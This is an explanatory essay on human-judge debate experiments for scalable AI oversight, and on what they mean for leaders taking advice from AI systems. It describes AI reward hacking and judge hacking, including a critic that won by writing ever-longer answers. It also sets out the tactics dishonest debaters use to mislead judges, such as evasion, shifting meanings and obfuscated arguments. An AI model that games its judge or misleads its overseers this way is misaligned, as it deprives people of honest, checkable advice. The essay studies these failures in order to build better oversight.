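# Human-judge debate experiments and their relevance to policy advice

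## How a debate experiment works and what it has to do with advice

A debate experiment tests whether people can get the right answer from experts they cannot check. Two debaters who know more than the judge argue for opposite answers to a question, and the judge picks one. AI safety researchers run these experiments because they expect AI systems to know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work, a problem they call scalable oversight. A head of government faces the same problem when an AI system that knows more than any adviser on the staff makes a recommendation. Neither the leader nor the staff can redo the analysis, and asking the system whether it is sure does not give them an independent check.

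Some governments are already in this position, or close to it. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). In the United States the practice is less formal. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a TIME magazine account in which President Donald Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present told the magazine that Grok replied that many would likely celebrate. Trump ordered the operation the following month, celebrations broke out, and officials said he was impressed. Democratic lawmakers later warned that chatbot answers on foreign policy could be inaccurate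 or manipulated, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

One good forecast is weak evidence that a source of advice is reliable. A coin flip would have had a 50% chance of getting a yes-or-no version of the question right, and nobody could look up the answer on the day Trump asked. To find out whether a way of taking advice works, somebody has to try it on many questions and count how often it leads to the right answer.

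### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using debate for this purpose comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written when all three were at OpenAI. In the game it describes, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains the other loses, so neither has a reason to let the other's weak arguments pass.

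"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows one line of argument without covering everything that could be said about beaches, the weather in February or other destinations such as Hawaii. An agent who abandons that line for a new one loses, so a short debate can stand in for a very long case. If both agents are strong, their choice of which line to argue is evidence about the lines they did not pursue.

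The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. They treat the hypothesis as empirical, so it might hold in one setting and fail in another.

An arithmetic example adapted from their paper shows why anyone would believe it. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge could never count them. But Alice must also say how many lie below 500,000, which commits her to a figure for the rest, and at least one of those two figures must be wrong. Bob names the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge only has to do some addition and this one check. If Alice had told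 the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning move. The method depends on the claim splitting cleanly and on Bob seeing which half is wrong. Later researchers found false arguments that break down into smaller steps, but in which an honest Bob cannot find the wrong step.

The general version of this is an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A judge who can only make quick checks can confirm some answers when a single expert supplies a proof. When two perfect opponents argue, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in long board games. Irving and colleagues insist that these are "analogies only". The judge in the theorem has limited time but never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The analogy also leaves out how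 an AI system would learn to debate well, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of the subject.

The 2018 paper acknowledges that real judges make mistakes. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may have no reply that works. Irving and colleagues had little evidence about human judges, since the judge in their only formal experiment was an image classifier. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed it to the classifier one pixel at a time. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. Some of that difference comes from the rules, because the classifier only had to choose between two digits in the debate.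 When it chose from all ten, and the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest side won 74.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They reported from informal play that lying was extremely difficult, and left formal experiments with people to later work.

### Questions with an answer key

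Researchers want to use debate for questions whose answers nobody can check, but to test whether debate works, they have to know which answers are right. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives an AI-written report on public policy as an example of work that is hard to check, because a reader who does not understand the science or the implications cannot tell whether the report is correct or how to improve it.

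Experimenters usually choose questions that are hard for the judge but easy for someone else. Researchers call this "sandwiching", because the AI's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. The expert supplies an answer key, which stays hidden until scoring, the non-expert acts as judge, and the experimenters measure how much closer the debate brings the non-expert to the expert's level. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did the same with mathematics problems, using the known answers to measure results but not in the debate training itself. They reasoned that anyone who had such answers in real life would simply use them. They list open-ended research and "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that lack known answers, and much of policy fits the second description.

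Experimenters also need to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person, so Irving and colleagues suggested making the debaters better informed rather than better at reasoning, by giving them a source that the judge cannot see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters each. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified, which could total at most 1.8% of an average story in each round. Since the stories are invented, general knowledge is almost no help, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer.

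Hiding a text from the judge makes for a clean experiment, but it tests only one disadvantage, a lack of information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that future AI systems will probably also exceed people in mathematics, logic and creativity, so they added tests in which a weaker AI model judged stronger ones that had the same information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test with human judges. The debaters were copies of a strong AI model, the judges were not experts in the scientific topics, and nobody had a hidden text. A political leader with an AI adviser probably has both disadvantages, because there are files the leader has no time to read and analysis that would be hard to follow even with the time.

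Most experiments also depart from the original game by assigning the sides, so that one debater has to defend the wrong answer. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers and hoped that both would end up telling the truth. But they recommended assigning sides in tests, partly because people who choose for themselves may prefer to be honest, and partly because an honest debater who can beat any liar has shown that honesty is the winning strategy.

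The main result of such an experiment is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final answer matches the answer key. With two answers to choose from, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. An accuracy gain is the difference, in percentage points, between judge accuracy after debate and accuracy under another arrangement, and it means little unless the reader knows what that arrangement was.

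Calibration is separate from accuracy. A judge is well calibrated if the answers given with 90% confidence turn out right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities and scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they asked for. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge scores −0.15 for putting 90% on the right answer and −3.32 for putting 90% on the wrong one. The best strategy under this rule is to state the probabilities one believes and to stop the debate when another round seems unlikely to add much. Calibration may matter more than accuracy for a leader, who can't look up the right answer after a cabinet meeting and whose own confidence is often the only signal of whether to act or to ask for more work.

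The simplest comparison for debate is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the two answers but hears no arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, treat this as the floor and a judge who can read the whole text as the ceiling. Carro and colleagues instead asked the same judges for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate, which separates the debate's effect from what the judges already thought. Most of these experiments also compare debate with consultancy.

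### The trouble with consultancy

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time, and the judge knows this is possible. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the comparison, doubled the adviser's word allowance so that judges could read as much argument per round as in a debate.

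A judge's score depends partly on how often the adviser is right. Consider a judge who accepts 80% of the adviser's answers, whether they are right or wrong. If the adviser is right on 50 of 100 questions, the judge accepts 40 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. The judge is therefore correct 50% of the time, the score expected from flipping a coin. If the adviser is right on 95 questions, the judge accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects one of the five wrong ones. The score rises to 77%, even though the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge who accepted every answer would have scored 95%.

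Judge accuracy reflects both the adviser's honesty and the judge's discernment. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) criticize debate experiments in general for this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly tell the truth, OpenTrust would beat any arrangement with a weak judge and strong debaters, even though it provides no oversight.

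The usual comparisons are also weak tests of debate. When the debaters have a text that the judge has never seen, direct answering is easy to beat because a judge who hears a debate has more information. Consultancy is also easy to beat when a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues, since few people would have doubted that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that it is worth showing that debate beats this kind of consultancy, but they do not think the result can show which method of oversight is best.

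They propose replacing judge accuracy with the agent score difference. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when an agent argues for it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when an agent argues for that one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The judge in the example above, who believes every agent at 80%, correctly scores zero, because that judge believes truthful and lying agents equally. In a small trial with an AI judge and 100 school mathematics problems, debate scored best on this measure, while consultancy scored well below a judge who had heard no arguments.

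The complaint seems to apply to some designs more than others. When a coin toss decides whether the adviser is right or wrong, a judge who believes right and wrong advisers equally often scores 50%, however trusting or suspicious the judge is. A judge who can tell them apart does better. For example, one who believes right advisers 90% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time scores 75%. Accuracy in this design therefore already captures much of what the agent score difference is meant to measure. The point about the low bar still stands, and Kenton and colleagues had conceded it in 2024, when they wrote that consultancy is probably a weak baseline and that a clear win over direct answering would be stronger evidence.

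Consultancy can be defended as representing the worst case. Companies train chatbots largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound right. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of this training, in which the adviser actively tries to mislead in half of the sessions. They acknowledge that a real model may be right more than half the time.

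A middle course, called open consultancy, is to let the adviser choose which answer to defend. When Kenton and colleagues tried this in 2024, the AI adviser chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and the AI judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. They behaved much like a judge who always believes an adviser that is right 80% of the time.

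This matters when applying the experiments to a leader's decisions. Suppose judges reach 85% accuracy with debate and 75% with coin-toss consultancy. If the leader's actual adviser is right 95% of the time, following the adviser's advice beats both. However, the leader does not know that the figure is 95%, and the errors may fall on important questions, including those where somebody had a motive to tamper with the system. An accuracy gain over coin-toss consultancy is evidence that debate helps protect against an adviser who has gone wrong, but it is poor evidence of debate's average value to someone whose adviser is mostly reliable.

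### Training a system and reaching a decision

People disagree over baselines partly because debate has two uses. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict becomes a reward, which shapes the model's behaviour over a great many debates. Once training is over, the system can answer without a debate. The other use is advice, where a leader with a decision to make listens to two opposed advisers, human or artificial, and then decides.

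Training can survive a fair number of wrong verdicts as long as true answers earn more reward than false ones on average. A consistent weakness in the judge is far more dangerous, because a model in training will tend to find it and learn to win by exploiting it, which researchers call judge hacking. In their 2026 mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept a weaker AI judge reliable for longer than training without an opponent did. But they had to limit the length of the critic's replies, because the judge favored long answers. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time.

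A leader, by contrast, has one question and perhaps one debate, so errors can't average out over many judgments. The leader needs this judgment to be right and needs to be able to tell when it might be wrong. OpenTrust is useless as a training method, but it would be a sensible policy for a leader with good independent grounds for trusting the system.

Most experiments with human judges are more directly relevant to making decisions than to training models. Their debaters are people, or AI models instructed to argue a side, and nobody trains a model on the verdicts. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues described such tests as a proxy for training, because the behaviour that matters in training appears only after a system has learned from the judge. The experiments are much closer to how somebody gets help with a decision, since in both cases a person hears the arguments and makes up their mind,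 although the questions differ.

When an experiment uses two fixed answers and an answer key, a debater cannot win by showing that nobody knows the answer, though a government adviser often ought to say so. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater could argue that a question is too hard to settle, and the judge was supposed to reward a debater who made that case successfully.

The other difference is that a policy recommendation combines predictions with a choice about what to value, and only the predictions could have an answer key. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael doubts that a truthful system would settle the choice of values just because someone could ask it what to do. Debaters would need to understand a person's values to know which arguments were relevant, but values differ between people, and people are often wrong about what they want.

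## Physics puzzles argued by human experts, 2019 and 2020

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI began the experiments with people that the 2018 paper had left for later. Barnes and Christiano continued them through 2020. The team was looking for rules under which someone who does not understand a subject can get honest answers from people who do. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) give the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. That physicist has a reason to be lazy, and to give wrong answers when the layperson won't notice. They argue that if nobody can find a way to keep human experts honest, it will probably be hard to train honest AI systems that know more than any expert.

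### The ice cube and its judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the melted ice therefore fills the space the cube took up below the surface. The team wanted puzzles like this, which attentive judges often got wrong and the debaters reliably got right.

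One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout. The other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that might work. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but preferred physics because the judge then has to cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts. They were strict about which puzzles they kept. One about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does but nobody on the team could explain why. Others caused trouble when somebody preparing the dishonest case noticed that it was quite reasonable. Many policy questions would not meet these standards, since advisers often know that a measure has worked elsewhere without knowing why, and more than one answer can often be reasonably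 defended.

The original plan was much like later studies. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare these judges' accuracy with that of two other groups, one that had read nothing and one that had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The single explanation is close to what Michael and colleagues later called consultancy.

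The online workers tended to rush, even when the team screened for clever ones. So the team brought in better judges and let them question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very capable and motivated people spent about an hour on one.

An hour of careful judging did not fix the problem, so the team concluded that the debates themselves were at fault, because the dishonest debater often evaded the honest one's attempts to pin down the flaw. They gave up the statistical comparisons and ran debates mostly among themselves, looking for ways the dishonest side could win and changing the rules to prevent them.

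### How dishonest debaters escaped

The simplest trick for a dishonest debater was to avoid answering questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater understood the question but replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?", and then changed the subject by asking a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

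The team responded with a structured format that prevents debaters from changing the subject. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, at most 250 characters in all, and then write objections to the other's argument. Each debater must concede or challenge every objection. The next round covers only one challenged objection, so the dispute narrows each time. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

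A lay judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can only guess which accusation to pursue, but the physicists know. At first the team let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder. Later they deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing. Barnes explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. An honest debater who has seen a real mistake can accept several deductions, because exposing the mistake wins the debate and makes up for the lost points. A dishonest debater who searches for a mistake that isn't there keeps losing points. The deduction also stops a dishonest debater from returning to the same question indefinitely and forcing a draw.

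Dishonest debaters also did well when they controlled the terms of the discussion. With the ice cube, for example, a debater could start by arguing that the water level must fall because the bubble takes up space below the waterline and its air escapes when the ice melts. Both premises can be true, but the answer depends on weight rather than space, and an honest debater who spends the whole debate attacking this argument may never get to explain that. The new rules required both sides to write at the same time and to make their own positive case before attacking the other's.

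The bubble story also shows a weakness in arguing about one claim at a time. If every claim is true and only the overall impression is false, the honest debater has no claim to attack. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the remedy, which was to add a question to every round asking which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to pursue that question and explain why the true claims do not support the conclusion.

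They also began asking judges which of two answers to a question was better, instead of whether a claim was true. Philosophers have long argued about whether "the King of France is bald" is false or something else, given that France has no king, and debaters could exploit similar uncertainties. Comparing answers also meant that a debater could say something was probable and beat an opponent who was too sure of it.

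Probabilities then caused a problem with the scoring. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's solution was to score debaters by how much probability they had put on the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 over the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so overconfidence lowers the expected score. A leader who remembers only which adviser was right last time is using the closest-answer rule that Barnes and Christiano abandoned.

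Asking which answer is better also has a drawback, Barnes told Filan, because it soon brings in the judge's preferences and ethics. Barnes recalled a team in American competitive debating that argued the judges should vote for it because its answer would make debating more fun, which would be good for students. Barnes doubted that banning such appeals would be desirable, because a ban would also make it impossible to debate what somebody should do.

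### Cross-examination

Narrow rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, since the judge saw each claim with little context and 250 characters left no space for definitions. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater wrote that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If "its displacement" means the volume of ice below the waterline, it does increase, but that doesn't make water spill. Water would spill if the combined volume of ice and air below the waterline increased, but it doesn't. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack. An honest debater could try to point out the switch, but judges found this hard to follow, and it did not work reliably.

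The team's solution was to let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy is the opponent just after writing the claim, before knowing which part the honest debater would attack. Here the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The honest debater can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any answer or refusal to answer, so a copy that varies its answers will contradict itself.

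In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that theorists believe is larger. The reason is similar to the one in the iceberg case. Suppose a dishonest debater lies about the result of a computation whose halfway state is too large to describe fully to the judge. A vague description of that state can seem to fit both halves of the computation, so the honest debater cannot tell which half to attack. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask for any single digit of the state and hold the opponent to the answer. Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

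The team could not save a copy of a human debater, as developers can with an AI model, so it needed substitutes. One was backtracking. If a debater gives an unexpected answer in cross-examination, the debate returns to the disputed claim, the debater commits to a meaning, and both sides continue from there. This works only if neither side abuses it. Another substitute was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed claim. In the 2020 proposal, the challenger won if the teammate's answer differed from the debater's so clearly that the challenger's own partner could tell which was which. One reader objected that a side about to lose should always issue this challenge, because its partner would guess right half the time. The researchers had not yet tried the method when they published it.

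Barnes told Filan that political debaters would probably refuse to follow rules like these. Barnes thought the rules suited someone who is paying for expert advice, knows nothing about the field and can make the experts compete on the buyer's terms. A leader choosing between advisers is in a fairly similar position, but would have to trust much of what the debaters said, because the final round settles only one small claim. Barnes also told Filan that the transcript is convincing only to someone who assumes the debaters would have challenged anything else that was wrong.

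### Reliable, or better than a baseline

By August 2020 the team was confident enough to invite people to challenge its protocol. Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would come from Mechanical Turk and have five minutes to judge the final round. The team also became more careful in choosing paid judges, accepting people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one question wrong on an easy physics quiz, so that they could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the puzzle themselves.

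The 2020 reports describe failures and remedies but do not give judge accuracy over a stated number of debates, so readers cannot compare this work with the percentages in later studies. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it and that "fiddling around" was closer.

The team worked this way because they wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, and they could see quickly whether it did. If a set of rules leads judges to the right answer 90% of the time, four or more wrong verdicts in ten debates should happen only about 1% of the time, so a few afternoons of debates can be enough to reject the rules. Detecting a rise in accuracy from a 75% baseline to 85% with reasonable confidence takes around 250 judgments under each arrangement. Barnes later argued in an online discussion that the need for so many judgments pushes researchers towards low-effort,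 shallow debates, and that they should instead use well-trained judges and ask whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability.

A gain over a baseline can also come from something other than good oversight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people helped by a chatbot answered hard questions better than people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, the people who talked to the chatbot least did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy can beat both baselines without anyone catching a chatbot mistake, and it stops providing oversight as the chatbot gets better.

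The 90% standard also has gaps. A few debates can show that rules fail, but they can't show that rules work, because rules that succeed only 75% of the time would still produce at least 18 right verdicts in 20 debates about 9% of the time. A 90% score also means little if judges could do as well without help, which is why the team looked for puzzles that judges often got wrong. Even then, a high score would not show that the debate was responsible, since one honest explanation might have worked as well. The team also told its judges that exactly one debater was honest, whereas a leader has no such assurance about two advisers, who may both be wrong.

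Which standard matters more depends on the use. A leader who has to decide today should welcome any method that raises the chance of being right from 60% to 70%. But they would be unwise to treat the outcome as settled, because three in ten such decisions would still be wrong, which only a measure of absolute reliability shows. Absolute reliability also matters in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe. That argument depends on a mostly trustworthy reward signal, and a gain over a weak baseline is not evidence that the signal is trustworthy.

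The stricter standard revealed a problem with the team's own protocol. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with an error that the honest debater could not locate, and none of their rules prevented this. Irving later wrote that the high standard had set these experiments apart from some later ones, which were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

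## The obfuscated-arguments problem

The obfuscated-arguments problem arises when one debater makes a false claim and the other can't identify which part of it is wrong. Bob didn't face this problem when Alice lied about the number of primes below one million, because he could always name the half of her claim that was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither knows which steps are bad. Such an argument is invalid because of a small number of bad steps, and it is so large that nobody is likely to find one with a simple search. The most the honest debater can say about any one step is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

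Obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate partly because honest arguments can look the same. An honest expert may also need a long argument in which nearly every step has to hold, and a dishonest opponent can say that it contains a mistake somewhere without saying where. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably isn't. Checking individual steps does little to help the judge tell the two apart, because every step checked in the honest argument turns out to be right, and so does almost every step in the obfuscated one.

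The honest debater could still win by persuading the judge that an opponent with a real objection would be able to point to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a last condition, that the honest debater can't persuade the judge of this. The claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know it only from experience of many similar cases, which is hard to turn into an argument that a layperson can follow.

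Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate perfectly might take more computation than any real debater has. Barnes and Christiano newly observed that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, and they give a recipe for doing so. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend and chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then does the same for the subclaim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or relying on many false claims, and doesn't need to know which ones are false.

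The team's existing rules don't help much. Cross-examination catches a debater who shifts between two meanings, but Alice can answer every question sincerely if she doesn't know where her mistake is. The small deduction for choosing what to debate next, which stops a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever, also lowers Bob's score while he searches for a mistake he can't find.

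### A large number and a physics tree

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors other than itself. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater runs one and offers a proof that it works. The proof has two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is reliable.

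The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, using about a thousand questions, and a widely used form of encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. The dishonest debater can then object to the honest proof in the same way, by insisting that one of its two steps is wrong without saying which.

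Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If so, the failure to find a mistake is evidence for the proof but little evidence for the other argument. They use the example because it is simple, and they found that the physics puzzles produced cases that were harder to tell apart.

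Barnes and Christiano drew the physics arguments as trees, in which each claim rests on the claims below it. In one tree, the dishonest debater supports the wrong answer to the puzzle, "It speeds up", by answering yes to two subquestions. If both of those answers were right, it would follow. Each yes rests on further subquestions, and so on down the tree. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every claim, and at all of the early branches it was unclear which half contained the flaw.

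The honest trees were not much easier to judge. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. The debaters disagreed most sharply over a claim that one side considered nearly 100% likely to be true and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They also expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one claim in a puzzle about three icebergs. The remedy was to rebuild that part of the argument from all the forces on the iceberg, including the slight lift from the air.

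### Checking five steps out of a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 50 for an even chance. Five checks that find no error are also very weak evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who began by thinking the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one false step should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 51%.

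Debate was supposed to avoid this by letting Bob lead the judge to the mistake. If Bob has to guess, he helps the judge no more than random choice would. When the debaters split a 128-step argument in half seven times, he has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching the false step.

Much the same difficulty arises when no step is plainly false but each is only probable. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99.9% certain, the conclusion has about a 90% chance of being right. If each step is 99% certain, the chance is about 37%. A leader might well act on the first argument and should not act on the second, but a judge looking at a single step can hardly tell whether it fails once in a thousand times or once in a hundred.

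Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument has to be small enough for the search to find a single mistake, or robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only when many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. In the complexity analogy, if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can rely only on conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a single expert can supply a proof that a judge with limited time can check using randomness. MA falls well short of PSPACE and NEXP, the classes in the earlier results.

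This is a serious restriction because experts often know more than they can prove to a layperson. They may be entitled to 90% confidence in an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over many cases. An argument that a layperson could check would have to do without those shortcuts or justify each one, and could become so long that even the expert couldn't say where a mistake in it would be.

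### Writing the whole argument out

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the first theoretical reply, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a less technical account of the work, sets out the rules. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge looks at only that step, so the judge's work stays about the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only a little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent who uses far more.

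In the account's example, a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher tells it to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the findings. The system has to predict what an expert would say about each study. An expert could never check all of those predictions during training, but a second system can go through them and point out one that the expert would reject.

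This avoids obfuscation because a person could judge every step, and both systems can predict that judgment. Bob has to read the whole argument, but reading it takes him about as much effort as writing it took Alice. The method seems well suited to legislation, where the full text already exists. The same account mentions Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws that gave him great power. The legislators who passed those laws did not notice this, but an equally able opponent could have gone through his bills clause by clause.

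The drawback is that Alice has to write everything out in steps that a person can judge. If she has learned a quick method from an enormous amount of data, a full justification might be about as long as the data. Letting her write a short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes would take much less work. But Bob would then have to choose a step before seeing its details, and he may have no idea which one is wrong. Alice could again use an obfuscated argument, such as dividing all the numbers below RSA-2048 into intervals and claiming that none of them contains a factor, and Bob would have to check them all.

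One possible remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. He could multiply two primes he chooses and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If the copy can't answer, Bob continues the debate with his own number, whose factors he knows. This works only if Bob's number looks just like the numbers in real debates. For some other cryptographic problems, even making up an example with a known answer is infeasible, so this can't be a general solution.

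### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol, first published in 2025, that gives the debaters different jobs and no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and in the last round the judge's answer shows how far off Bob was.

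Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. The earlier rounds have no verdict to check Bob's probabilities against, so the rules test his consistency by comparing the probability he gave a claim with the probabilities he now gives its parts.

To see why obfuscation stops working, suppose that one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and says that the conclusion, which needs all of them, is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.99 points the other time, for an average of zero. Saying that 99% is too high also averages zero. In the original game, Bob lost if he couldn't find the mistake, but here Alice gains nothing from a mistake that neither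 of them can find. The rules also give her a reward at the start if Bob's first estimate favours her answer, but in this case it doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can limit her to barely more than that starting reward, using computation comparable to hers. Bob's computation stays comparable only if Alice makes few subclaims per round, because it grows exponentially with their number. With ten subclaims per round, the relevant factor in the proof is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but a developer would still have to find him by training.

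Bob can also use the same reply against an honest argument, which is the bigger limitation. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can still say that exactly one is false and that nobody knows which. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion, but each of his probabilities is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can earn only 0.01 by correcting one of them.

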